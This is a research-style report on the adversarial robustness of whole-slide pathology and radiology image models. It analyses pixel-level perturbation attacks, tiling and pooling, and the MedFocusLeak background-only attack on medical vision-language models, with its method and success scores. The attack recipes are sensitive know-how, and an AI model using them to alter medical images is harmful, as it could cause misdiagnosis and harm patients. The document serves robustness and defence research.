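# Adversarial robustness of whole-slide and high-resolution medical images

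## Large medical images, adversarial perturbations and the three claims

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image's pixel values that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. People usually don't notice the change. Researchers have computed such perturbations against models that analyze skin photographs, retinal images, radiographs and CT scans. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists misdiagnosis, insurance fraud and a loss of confidence in medical AI among the possible consequences.

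Digital pathology is a newer target of adversarial attacks. It uses whole-slide images, which are digital scans of entire glass slides of tissue. A whole-slide image often has billions of pixels, compared with a few million in a chest radiograph, and much of it may show empty glass. These features have prompted three claims: that an image with little background leaves little room to hide a perturbation, that whole-slide images are harder to attack than smaller images, and that the quality of segmentation (software's division of an image into regions) determines how well an attack works and how easy it is to detect. All three depend on how a slide is processed between the scanner and the model's output.

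### From glass slide to result

A laboratory cuts tissue into very thin slices, mounts them on glass and stains them, most often with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei blue to purple and most other structures pink. A scanner then photographs the slide through a microscope lens. At the common setting of 40× magnification, one pixel covers about 0.25 µm of tissue. *A Clinical-grade Universal Foundation Model for Intraoperative Pathology* (2025) used slides scanned at 40× on two scanner models, an Aperio AT2 and a Philips Ultra-Fast Scanner, each with its own file format. Each of the 54 slide images in *Comparison of Different Methods for Tissue Segmentation in Histopathological Whole-Slide Images* (2017) measured roughly 100,000 by 220,000 pixels at a spacing of about 0.24 µm, or about 22 billion pixels covering some 24 by 53 mm of glass.

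Scanners save each slide in one file as an image pyramid, with the full-resolution scan at the base and successively smaller copies above it, so that software can open the slide at low magnification without reading every pixel. Halving the magnification divides the pixel count by four, so a slide with 22 billion pixels at 40× has 5.5 billion at 20× and about 1.4 billion at 10×.

Even the reduced versions are too big for most models. Asif, Rajpoot and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology*, say that processing a whole slide at once is usually computationally infeasible. Most methods therefore cut the slide into small squares, which this report calls tiles and papers often call patches.

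Tissue detection is the segmentation step before the cutting, and it separates tissue from bare glass. *SCOUT* (Tommasino and Rinaldi, 2026) places it at the start of most pipelines and divides the available methods into thresholding and trained networks. Thresholding usually relies on Otsu's method, which finds the brightness or colour cut-off that best splits the pixels into two groups, here pale glass and coloured tissue. The result is a mask, a map that marks which pixels belong to a region.

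For example, the pipeline in *Fully Automatic Content-Aware Tiling Pipeline for Pathology Whole Slide Images* (2024) shrinks the slide to 5,000 by 5,000 pixels, applies Otsu's threshold, deletes specks of fewer than 25 pixels and then slightly widens the remaining regions. *Towards Unsupervised Cancer Subtyping* (2019) instead uses a thumbnail in which each pixel represents one tile, and trims the mask by one pixel all round to exclude tiles that are partly glass. Whether the mask is widened or trimmed determines how much bare glass reaches the model.

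Software next lays a grid over the tissue and cuts out the tiles, commonly 224 to 512 pixels wide, and may filter them again. In *Benchmarking Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Survival Prediction* (2026), the pipeline extracts tiles of 256 by 256 pixels at about 0.45 µm per pixel, discards blurry ones and corrects colours for staining differences. The number of tiles per slide varies widely with the tissue, magnification and tile size. *A Clinical-grade Universal Foundation Model for Intraoperative Pathology* reports about 50 million tiles of 512 by 512 pixels from 81,667 slides, an average of roughly 600 per slide. The example slide in *Towards Unsupervised Cancer Subtyping*, which its caption presents as average, has at least one billion pixels of tissue, enough to fill about 20,000 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels.

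Each tile then goes through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers known as features. The encoder is nowadays often a pathology foundation model, a large network that its developers have trained on huge numbers of tiles and that users apply without further training. An aggregator combines the features of all tiles into one result for the slide. In the notation of Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, a slide with N tiles x₁, …, x_N gives

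fᵢ = φ(xᵢ) for every tile, and z = A(f₁, …, f_N) for the slide,

where φ is the encoder and A the aggregator. Many aggregators use attention, which in its simplest form is a weighted average:

z = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_N f_N, with weights that add up to 1.

The attention weight aᵢ is tile i's share of the slide's result. A small classifier converts z into a diagnosis, a tumour subtype or, in the breast cancer benchmark, a risk score for the patient. The encoder processes each tile separately, so a change to one tile alters only that tile's features, and whether the slide's result also changes depends on the aggregator.

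### The shorter route of a radiograph

A digital chest radiograph typically measures 2,000 to 3,000 pixels on a side, and a mammogram can reach about 4,000 on its longer side, so both have roughly four to fifteen million pixels. Software usually shrinks the whole image to the model's fixed input size. Common encoders have input sizes from 224 by 224 pixels (about 50,000 in total) to 896 by 896 (about 800,000). A radiograph of 2,500 by 3,000 pixels shrunk to the larger size has about one-ninth as many pixels as before. The smaller image still covers the whole original area, including the lungs, the air beside the body and the letter that marks the patient's left side.

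Google's MedGemma 1.5, a vision-language model (one that takes an image and text and answers in text), uses both routes. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the software splits a CT or MRI volume into slices and rescales each to 896 by 896 pixels. This enlarges the slices, because the volumes Google used had at most 512 by 512 pixels per slice. For a slide, the software instead computes a tissue mask at 5× magnification, picks 5×, 10× or 20× at random for the tiles, cuts non-overlapping tiles of 896 by 896 pixels from the tissue and keeps a random selection of at most 126.

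At that limit the model receives about 100 million pixels, compared with 5.5 billion for the slide in the earlier example at 20×. A change anywhere in a selected CT slice reaches the encoder, even if only in resampled form, whereas a change to a whole-slide image reaches it only if it falls in an area that the tissue mask keeps and the random draw selects.

### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

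Dong and colleagues define an adversarial example formally. Let x be an image, y its correct label and f a model. An attacker adds a perturbation δ and obtains

x̂ = x + δ, with f(x̂) ≠ y and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the magnitude budget ε is the most that any value may change. Papers usually give ε as a fraction of 255 because each colour channel of an ordinary image runs from 0 to 255. Liu and colleagues set it at 4/255 in their main experiments, so a value of 150 could end anywhere from 146 to 154. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models with radiographs and other medical images in *When Background Matters* and allowed 16/255, which widens the range to 134 to 166.

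The magnitude budget does not limit how much of the image an attacker may change, so Liu and colleagues add a scope budget, K, the maximum number of tiles that may change. An attack that changes every pixel of an image by an invisible amount has the same ε as one that changes a single tile by the same amount per pixel. Comparing attacks on slides with attacks on radiographs by ε alone is therefore misleading.

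Two methods of computing δ recur throughout the literature. Both use the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and its gradient ∇L, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to move to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

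Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and, after each, pulls any value that has strayed further than ε from the original back to the limit, an operation written Π:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = Π( x̂ₜ + α · sign(∇L(x̂ₜ)) ).

The basic iterative method (BIM), which Liu and colleagues use alongside FGSM, follows the same update rule. The choice of L determines the attack's goal. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack steers the model towards a chosen one. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not know which diagnostic task the hospital runs, so L could not depend on a label. They defined L as the mean squared difference between the slide's features before and after the attack, and maximised it. If the features change enough, every classifier that depends on them may fail.

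A white-box attack uses access to the model's parameters, which are needed to compute gradients. Liu and colleagues consider this access realistic for the encoder and the aggregator, whose parameters are available at deployment, and treat only the final classifier as unknown. An attacker with no access to parameters usually uses a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on a substitute model and applying it to the target, hoping that the two models rely on similar features. Ghosh and colleagues assume an attacker in this position, who can reach the target only through its public interface, with few or no trial queries, but knows the ordinary preprocessing steps and can download substitute models.

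An attacker's options also depend on what they know about the patient's tissue, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*. An attacker with an exact digital copy of the tile can compute a perturbation for that tile alone. An attacker who knows only the tissue class can compute one pattern for the whole class. An attacker with neither needs a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that works on images that weren't used to compute it.

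### Where an image could be altered

All of these attacks require someone to change the image file, and there are four obvious places to do it. Compromised scanner software could alter the image before saving it. An intruder or insider could replace files in the hospital's image archive. Someone could intercept and alter an image on its way from the archive to the computer that runs the model. Whoever uploads an image to an outside service could also alter it first, which is the case that best fits Ghosh and colleagues' assumptions. These opportunities don't make an attack likely, and Dong and colleagues grant that it can be hard to imagine how such attacks would work in practice.

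Where an attacker adds a perturbation affects what processing it must survive. A perturbation added at the scanner or in the archive goes through file compression, tissue detection, resampling between pyramid levels and colour correction. It must also line up with the grid the software uses to cut tiles, or tolerate a shift. A perturbation added after tiling avoids all of this but requires access to the pipeline's internals. In their whole-slide test, Wang and colleagues added their pattern to the tiles just before the encoder. Their result therefore applies most directly to an attacker who has such access, or who can predict the preprocessing well enough to do without it.

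### Three senses of "background"

Ghosh and colleagues use "background" to mean everything outside the diagnostic region, while pathology papers mostly use it to mean bare glass. The word covers at least three things, and a slide pipeline handles them differently.

| Sense | In a radiograph, mammogram or CT slice | In a whole-slide image | Fate in the slide pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare glass or empty field | Air around the body, black borders | Glass with no tissue on it | Tissue detection removes most of it |
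| Normal tissue outside the lesion | Healthy lung, breast or brain | Healthy tissue around a tumour | Remains, often in tiles of its own |
| Labels and marks | Side markers, text in the image | Pen marks, printed slide labels | Filters remove some of it |

*Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2016) reports that background, or bare glass, made up about 82% of each slide on average. At that share, a slide of 22 billion pixels would have 18 billion pixels of glass and 4 billion of tissue. The figure is ten years old, comes from one collection and relies on an automatic threshold rather than hand-drawn outlines, so it should not be taken as typical of pathology in general. A slide with a few thin needle biopsies will have more glass, and one with a large surgical specimen will have less. The figure still shows that a scanned slide can contain plenty of empty space, most of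 which the pipeline does not pass on.

Some background glass does reach the encoder. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Histopathology Foundation Models for Kidney Digital Pathology Images* (2026) describes a filter that drops a tile only if more than 90% of its pixels are background. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025), at least 10% of a tile's pixels must be tissue, which amounts to the same limit. A tile of 224 by 224 pixels could therefore have about 45,000 pixels of glass, out of about 50,000, and still pass. Such tiles lie at the edges of the tissue. Tiles from the interior have little glass, except those of fatty tissue, which Wang and colleagues point out are mostly empty space. Laboratory processing dissolves the fat and leaves the cells as pale, hollow outlines.

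Pen marks are a smaller problem. Pathologists draw on slides to point out regions, and *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) lists these annotations alongside accidental artefacts of preparation and scanning. The kidney benchmark removes a tile only when ink of any one colour covers more than 5% of it, so smaller amounts of ink stay in the data.

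The senses of "background" differ most for normal tissue. No tissue detector removes normal tissue, because the model needs it, since a slide without cancer contains no other kind. In a lymph node with a small metastasis, nearly all the tissue lies outside the lesion, and a typical tile contains no tumour. Under Ghosh and colleagues' definition, that tissue is background.

### Where the three claims come from

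The claim about background comes from the limitations section of *When Background Matters*. In that paper's attack, a segmentation model, MedSAM, outlines the region of diagnostic interest, and the software perturbs only the ten largest square areas outside the outline. Ghosh and colleagues write that the attack's impact "may be reduced" for images such as pathology slides, where the "inherently limited" background leaves less space for a perturbation.

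They present this as a conjecture, and their test images were X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound and skin images, with no pathology images among them. The argument is sound for attacks that can only alter the background, since these need some background to alter. It doesn't apply to the attacks of Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, which perturb tiles of tissue directly. Even for a background-only attack, whether a slide has enough room depends on what counts as background. A tile from the interior of the tissue has little empty glass, but a slide with a small tumour has plenty of normal tissue that could count.

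In *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, Liu and colleagues write that the gigapixel scale of slides makes conventional attacks "infeasible without substantial adaptation". They argue that attacking all the tiles of a slide at once would take too much computation and make the attack less stealthy. Both reasons apply to methods designed for photographs and used on slides unchanged. They don't imply that a slide model resists a method designed for slides, and the paper goes on to develop one that lowered accuracy on several tasks by changing a single tile. The stronger claim that whole-slide images are harder to attack than smaller images needs a comparison in which the attacker has similar access and comparable budgets for both, which Liu and colleagues did not set out to make.

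The claim about segmentation also comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who call their attack's success "bottlenecked" by the need for a segmentation model that can isolate the background. They did not vary the quality of the masks, so the bottleneck is an inference from the method's design. The broader claim that segmentation also determines how easily someone finds the attack extends that inference. If the mask misses part of a lesion, the perturbation may spread onto the area that a radiologist inspects most closely. This is plausible, though at 16/255 the change could also be visible on a smooth dark background, where an accurate mask would put it.

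Two separate segmentation steps further complicate the claim for slides. The attacker may segment the lesion to avoid altering it, while the hospital's pipeline uses tissue detection to decide which parts of the slide the model receives. An error in the attacker's mask can put the perturbation on diagnostic tissue. An error in tissue detection can pass altered glass regions to the model or leave out diagnostic tissue, and leaving out that tissue can produce a wrong result even without an attacker.

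## What calculation predicts about background area, image size and pooling

Calculation can settle some claims about background and image size before any experiment. The gradient that FGSM and PGD use to compute a perturbation also gives an estimate of what an attacker can achieve by changing only some of the pixels. For slides, the aggregator's formula shows how much a few altered tiles change the result.

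### A perturbation confined to one region

For a small change δ, the loss changes by approximately

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_d δ_d,

where d is the number of pixel values and gᵢ is the gradient at the i-th of them. Suppose that a mask M marks the background and that the attacker may change only the values inside it, each by at most ε. The sum is largest when every value in the mask moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, which is an FGSM step restricted to the mask. Each term then equals ε|gᵢ|, so

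largest increase in loss ≈ ε × (sum of |gᵢ| inside M) = ε × |M| × ḡ,

where |M| is the number of values in the mask and ḡ is their mean absolute gradient.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues prove the version of this result without a mask in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They point out that the effects of an adversarial perturbation on each value add up, whereas those of random noise mostly cancel. If each value moves by ε in a random direction, the typical change in loss grows only with the square root of |M|. For 50,000 values with similar gradients, the adversarial perturbation therefore has about 224 times the effect of random noise of the same magnitude, which makes random noise a useful control in experiments.

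The formula multiplies area by sensitivity, so area alone doesn't determine the outcome. In an invented example, two greyscale images are each 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Background fills 40% of image A and 5% of image B, and ε is 16/255, or about 0.063.

| Image | Background pixels | Mean absolute gradient in the background | Largest increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
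| A | 400,000 | 0.00001 | 0.25 |
| B, equally sensitive background | 50,000 | 0.00001 | 0.03 |
| B, background eight times as sensitive | 50,000 | 0.00008 | 0.25 |

Suppose that a two-class model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.60 and that the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. A loss increase of 0.25 lowers the probability to 0.47, which changes the model's answer. An increase of 0.03 lowers it only to 0.58. Image B is therefore safer if the two backgrounds are equally sensitive, but it loses this advantage if its background is eight times as sensitive as the other image's. Such differences are plausible, since a side marker that happened to accompany disease in the training data could have a steep gradient, while a black border could have almost none.

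Black borders and white glass also leave less room for perturbation than their area suggests, because a pixel value of 0 can only rise and a value of 255 can only fall. If positive and negative gradients are equally common, about half the values in such a region cannot move in the useful direction, and the bound falls by half. The formula also doesn't account for whether anyone would notice the change, although noise in a flat region can stand out statistically.

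Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the area part of this prediction. They ran PGD against a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, letting it change only a randomly chosen share of the pixel values in each. When they plotted success against ε multiplied by that share, the curves for different shares nearly coincided. Smaller networks on two collections of smaller images behaved the same way. An attacker can therefore make up for a smaller area with a larger ε. An attack on image B at 16/255 should do about as well as one on image A at 2/255.

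They also report that success dropped markedly only once the share fell below about 10%. Success depends on the product, so a larger ε moves the drop to a smaller share, and 10% is not a general safety threshold. The experiment used random subsets scattered over both the object and its surroundings. On average, these have the same mean gradient as the whole image, but a background mask may not. The result therefore supports the role of area when sensitivity is equal, but doesn't show how sensitive medical models are to their backgrounds.

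The shape of the background also matters if an attack needs large squares, like the one by Ghosh and colleagues, which uses the ten largest it can find. The 50,000 background pixels of image B could form a strip 50 pixels wide along one edge. Ten squares of 50 by 50 pixels would then cover half of it. The background could also consist of 500 separate gaps of 10 by 10 pixels, like the spaces in a tile of glandular tissue. Ten squares would then cover only 1,000 pixels, or 2% of the background, and the largest increase in loss would fall from 0.03 to 0.0006. Fragmented background would therefore hinder this attack and others that work in blocks, but not background attacks in general, since a mask could follow the background pixel by pixel.

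All these figures rely on a linear approximation, which is most accurate for small changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients explained most of the vulnerability they measured, but they tested changes of only 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. Ghosh and colleagues allow changes about twelve times as large. Their attack also includes an attention-shift loss, which redirects the model's attention towards the altered background. This in effect raises ḡ in the formula while the attack runs, so a gradient measured on the unaltered image may understate the damage.

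If researchers hold ε and area constant and move the mask, attack success should depend on the summed gradient inside it. If they compare regions of different area but equal sensitivity, success should depend on ε times area. An experiment that compares images with large and small backgrounds without measuring sensitivity can't separate the effect of area from that of sensitivity.

### More pixels and larger gradients

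It might seem that a small change per pixel matters less in a larger image. The usual theoretical argument points the other way, because a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. Consider a single artificial neuron connected directly to d pixel values. Networks usually start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√d, which keeps the neuron's output at a stable scale whatever the number of inputs. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight changes the output by roughly

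ε × d × (1/√d) = ε√d.

Earlier work had predicted growth in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this prediction by accounting for the shrinking weights, and proved the square-root rule for a wide class of untrained fully connected and convolutional networks. Their theorems do not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Vision transformers, which many pathology encoders use, have these connections, so applying the rule to them is an extrapolation.

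Training could remove the effect, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also measured it in trained networks. They enlarged the 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, which added no information, and trained networks of very similar structure at each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the summed gradient grew with √d, and vulnerability grew with it. An image with 256 pixels per side has 64 times as many values as one with 32, so by this rule the summed gradient should be eight times as large.

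Adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data, weakened this dependence and eventually eliminated it, though accuracy began to fall around the point where it disappeared. A second test used about 80,000 photographs that actually had 256 by 256 pixels. Adversarially trained networks achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on shrunken copies. Shrinking an image therefore removes useful information, even though it leaves an attacker fewer values to change.

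A rival explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to the geometry of the data. In a space of very many dimensions, almost every point can lie close to a boundary between classes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that the proofs require data spread widely through the space. Real images are not spread this way because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, increasingly so at higher resolution. Godfrey and colleagues later compared several theories with their own measurements. Formulas based on locally linear behaviour matched, but one formula from the geometric account did not obviously fit. They do not call that formula wrong, because it follows from a chain of inequalities that other approximations might change.

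For medical images, d should be the number of values in the encoder's input. An input of 896 by 896 pixels has 16 times as many values as one of 224 by 224, so the rule predicts four times the first-order effect at equal ε, provided that the networks are otherwise alike and their training did nothing to suppress gradients. The rule should not be applied to a whole slide's pixel count, which would give an enormous predicted vulnerability. The pooling formulas below show why that prediction is wrong. The argument does show that a higher pixel count alone gives no protection.

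### What survives shrinking

Suppose that software shrinks a radiograph, or produces a slide's lower magnifications, by replacing each block of s by s pixels with the average. If the changes to the s² pixels are independent of each other and have a typical size of ε, the average changes by about

ε / √(s²) = ε/s.

If all the pixels in the block move by ε in the same direction, the average also moves by ε. Reading a slide at 10× instead of 40× means s = 4, so independent noise of 4/255 shrinks to about 1/255, and rounding to whole pixel values may remove part of what remains. A coherent change of 4/255 is not reduced. Resizing the radiograph from 2,500 by 3,000 pixels to 896 by 896 gives an s of about 3, so independent noise of 16/255 falls to about 5/255.

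An attacker who knows that the image will be shrunk by averaging can compute the attack through that step. The gradient at each original pixel in a block is 1/s² of the gradient at the shrunken pixel and has the same sign, so the attack moves the whole block in one direction. The s² gradients add up to the gradient at the shrunken pixel, and the largest increase in loss is the same as for an attack on the shrunken image itself. Averaging weakens perturbations computed without accounting for the shrinking, but it gives no first-order protection against this attack.

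Alignment is the main practical difficulty. If the software's blocks are offset from the attacker's by half a block in both directions, each output pixel averages parts of four of the attacker's blocks. When the changes in those blocks have unrelated signs, the output pixel typically changes by ε/2 instead of ε. Coarser patterns lose less because the changes in neighbouring blocks tend to have the same sign. Shrinking also hinders attacks on fragmented background, because no output pixel in a gap narrower than s pixels contains only background.

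Some resizing methods read only one pixel from each block instead of averaging. The attacker then needs to change only that pixel. With s = 4 this is one pixel in 16, and the encoder receives the same perturbation as if the attacker had changed all of them. The protection from shrinking therefore depends on the resizing method as well as the scale.

Deep networks also generally shrink images internally, from layer to layer, and attacks can exploit this down-sampling. In *DBA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built such an attack and tested it on two segmentation models, DDANet and CaraNet, with images from the Kvasir-SEG polyp collection. They report that the attack was effective, hard to notice and transferable between models. The result shows that down-sampling can be a point of attack, but the models outlined polyps rather than classifying slides, so the study does not measure how a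 slide's image pyramid affects a perturbation.

How a network shrinks its data internally also affects its robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared small networks that did this by averaging, by taking the maximum, or by skipping positions (a strided layer). Accuracy was nearly the same, and the averaging networks were the most robust, as the theory predicted. But they were still more vulnerable than predicted, with gradients about ten times as large after training as before it.

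An experiment on shrinking images should include random noise, a perturbation computed at full resolution without accounting for resizing, and one computed through the resizing step. The calculation predicts that averaging will weaken the first two and leave the third almost unchanged if the grids align.

### Mean pooling and the number of altered tiles

Mean pooling is the simplest aggregator and gives each of the N tiles an equal weight of 1/N. If an attacker alters K tiles and their features change by Δf₁, …, Δf_K, the slide's features change by

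Δz = (Δf₁ + … + Δf_K) / N.

Yao (2022), in *Combating Extreme Adversarial Vulnerabilities in WSI Classification*, attacked a lung cancer classifier by altering fewer than 20 tiles per slide, out of an average of 13,255. Under mean pooling, 20 tiles would have 0.15% of the total weight. To move z as far as an attack on every tile would, the attacker would have to move the features of each altered tile about 663 times as far. This is unlikely to be possible with most encoders, so an attacker with a small scope budget should fail except on slides already close to the boundary between two diagnoses.

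Altering all the tiles removes this protection. Let Gᵢ be the sum of absolute pixel gradients that tile i would have if its features reached the classifier without being averaged with others. Mean pooling divides every gradient by N, but there are also N tiles to alter, and the largest increase in loss is approximately

ε × (G₁ + … + G_N) / N,

which is simply the average over the tiles. To first order, the slide is as vulnerable as a typical single tile, whether it has 600 tiles or 13,000. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem on average pooling leads to the same result for untrained networks: the averaging cancels the growth that the square-root rule would otherwise predict from the additional pixels.

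Under mean pooling, whether a slide is harder to attack than a radiograph depends on how the experiment sets the scope budget. Larger slides should be harder to attack in proportion to N if the attacker may alter the same number of tiles on every slide, but size should make little difference if the attacker may alter the same percentage. The derivation assumes that the attacker has the resources to compute a perturbation for every tile.

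### Attention and the logarithm of the tile count

Attention removes the guarantee of equal weights. In the form that Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) introduced in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, a small network assigns each tile a score eᵢ, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e_N)).

Suppose that a tile starts with weight a and the attacker raises its score by r without affecting the others. Its new weight is

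a′ = a·exp(r) / (1 − a + a·exp(r)),

which reaches one half when r = ln((1 − a)/a). For a tile that starts at the average weight of 1/13,255, the required increase is ln(13,254), or about 9.5. The slide's features then lie halfway between those of the altered tile and the weighted average of all the rest.

| Tiles on the slide | Share of 20 tiles under mean pooling | Score increase for one tile to reach half the attention |
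|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.3% | 6.4 |
| 13,255 | 0.15% | 9.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 11.5 |

Having ten times as many tiles in a slide reduces the influence of a fixed number of tiles tenfold under mean pooling, but under attention it adds only about 2.3 to the score those tiles need to hold the same share of attention. Altering several tiles reduces the increase each one needs. If the scores of 20 average tiles rise together, each must increase by about 6.5 for the group to hold half the attention.

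Equal starting weights are a simplification that often makes the attack look harder than it is. *ASMIL* (Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a known problem called over-concentration, in which attention models assign most of the weight to a few tiles. If a tile already holds 10% of the attention, its attention score needs to rise by only 2.2 for it to reach half, while an unimportant tile on the same slide could need a rise of more than 9.5. An attacker who can read the weights, as Yao's method does, would start with the tiles that already hold the most attention.

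The tanh function may also keep the score from rising by the required amount, although the limit it sets may be too high to matter. In Ilse and colleagues' basic version, the score is a weighted sum of numbers that tanh keeps between −1 and 1. The gated version multiplies each of these numbers by another between 0 and 1. In both versions the score therefore stays between −B and B, where B is the sum of the absolute weights. With 128 weights of average absolute size 0.05, B is 6.4, and one tile on a slide of 13,255 tiles that all start with a score of 0 could reach at most 4.3% of the attention. With 256 such weights, B is 12.8, and the same tile could reach more than 96%.

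Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, give the general form of this limit. If the highest and lowest of N scores differ by at most D, no weight can exceed exp(D)/N. They measured D in Gemma 2B, a language model, while it processed about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of computer code. D averaged 5.7 across the model's attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights, and ranged up to 14.8. With 13,255 tiles, the average value would cap any one weight at about 2%, while the highest would impose no limit. These values come from a language model processing ordinary input, and an attacker would try to push scores beyond their ordinary range. Researchers would need to measure D in a slide model, both on ordinary slides and under attack.

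A low cap also hampers diagnosis because it limits the attention on a real metastasis that fills a few tiles, just as it does on an altered tile. Ye and colleagues propose a sigmoid-based replacement for softmax that spreads weight more evenly among high-scoring tiles. If 100 other tiles had scores near the top of the function's range, an altered tile could gain only about 1% of the attention. However, they use this function only in a reference model that they discard after training, so the deployed aggregator still uses softmax.

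The attention calculation assumes that changing one tile leaves the other tiles' scores and features unchanged. This is false for aggregators such as TransMIL, where tiles exchange information before pooling. The calculation also assumes that raising a tile's attention weight is enough for an attack to succeed, but the tile must also carry misleading features. Raising the weight and making the features misleading can conflict. Yao found that stronger perturbations eventually lost effect because the altered tiles lost attention. Where the assumptions hold, the success of an attack on a fixed number of tiles should decline only slowly with slide size and depend strongly on the tiles' initial weights. These weights matter most, and experiments that report only the number of altered tiles omit them.

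### Max pooling and the direction of the error

Max pooling in its simplest form takes the highest tile score as the slide's score. This matches Ilse and colleagues' starting rule that a group of images is positive if at least one member is. A cancer detector with threshold t therefore classifies the slide as positive whenever any tile scores above t.

To produce a false positive, an attacker needs to raise only one tile's score above t, however many tiles the slide has. More tiles make this easier, because the attacker can choose the most vulnerable one. If one tile in a thousand were vulnerable at a given ε, a slide with 13,255 tiles would have about 13 suitable targets.

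A false negative requires the attacker to push every positive tile below t. If a tumour fills 500 tiles and the scope budget is 20, the attack can't succeed at any ε. Even with an unlimited scope budget, a single failure would defeat the attack. If the attacker could suppress each tile with a probability of 99%, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of suppressing all 500 would be 0.7%. For a metastasis of three tiles, it would be 97%. Neighbouring tiles of the same tumour resemble each other, so the outcomes would not be independent, and the chance for the large tumour could be considerably higher. In experiments, false negatives should become rarer as the lesion grows, but false positives should not become rarer as the slide grows. An overall attack success rate hides this difference, so studies should report the two errors separately.

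Some models apply the maximum to each feature instead of to a diagnostic score. One altered tile can then raise any feature, but it can't lower a feature whose highest value comes from another tile. Whether this favours false positives or false negatives depends on how the classifier uses the features.

Attention pooling permits a shortcut to a false negative that max pooling of scores does not. An altered tile that the encoder represents as benign and that receives most of the attention reduces the weight of all the tumour tiles without altering any of them. Suppressing the tumour's own tiles is likely to be harder, because slides often contain redundant evidence. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, searched slides from BRACS, a collection of breast tissue slides, for small sets of tiles sufficient to preserve an attention model's diagnosis with little loss of confidence. About 73% of the validation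 slides had at least two non-overlapping sets of eight tiles that did so. Removing the tiles with the most attention lowered the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.033 across nine datasets and nine kinds of aggregator. An altered tile, however, unlike a removed one, stays in the weighted average and can still draw attention away from the rest.

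## Experiments that confine the perturbation to the background

MedFocusLeak, an attack by Ghosh and colleagues, perturbs only the background, so it tests the claim about background more directly than attacks that may change the whole image. It targets the written findings of a vision-language model and succeeds if the model reports something false but believable about the same kind of scan. In one published example, the model described a brain MRI with a possible tumour as completely normal.

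### How MedFocusLeak works

The attack first uses a language model to change the medical meaning of the correct findings with a few small edits, such as replacing "left" with "right" or "mild" with "moderate". It writes the false findings on a blank white image, then alternately adjusts the image with PGD and the text with word substitutions until both converge. The final image is used as a target because its features represent the false diagnosis.

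In the patient's image, only the ten largest squares outside MedSAM's outline may change. If Mₖ is a mask with the value 1 inside these squares and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

x̂ = clip(x + Mₖ ⊙ δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and clip keeps every value within the valid range. At each step the software takes random crops of the altered image and changes δ to bring their features closer to those of the target. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The features come from four versions of CLIP, a family of encoders that learned to match images with captions. Using several encoders makes the perturbation more likely to transfer to an unknown model.

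A model may ignore the altered squares and continue to base its answer on the lesion. To prevent this, Ghosh and colleagues add a loss that compares the total attention on the diagnostic region, A_fg, with the total attention on the background, A_bg:

L_attn = log A_fg − log A_bg.

Lowering this loss moves attention from the lesion to the background. The attack minimises a weighted sum of it and the feature-matching loss.

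The published description leaves out details that matter for repeating the experiment. Ghosh and colleagues take the attention values from the block in which a model combines image and text, but the only substitute models they name are CLIP encoders, which process images and text separately and have no such block. They also don't say whether the ten squares may overlap. If overlaps are allowed, a standard search for large squares would mostly return one big square and copies of it shifted by a pixel or two, so the attack would alter much less area than ten separate squares would cover.

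### Scores on six models

Ghosh and colleagues assembled 1,000 images with written findings from three public collections, MIMIC-CXR, SkinCAP and MedTrinity. They set ε to 16/255 and ran the attack for 300 steps of 1/255 each. They tested it on two general models with public parameters (InternVL-8B and QwenVL-7B), two medical models (BioMedLlama-Vision and MedVLM-R1) and two commercial models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

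A language model compared the target model's answers to the original and altered images and gave a score from 0 to 1, here called the misdirection score. MedFocusLeak scored 0.79 on InternVL, 0.75 on QwenVL, 0.68 on BioMedLlama, 0.48 on both GPT-5 and Gemini, and 0.40 on MedVLM-R1.

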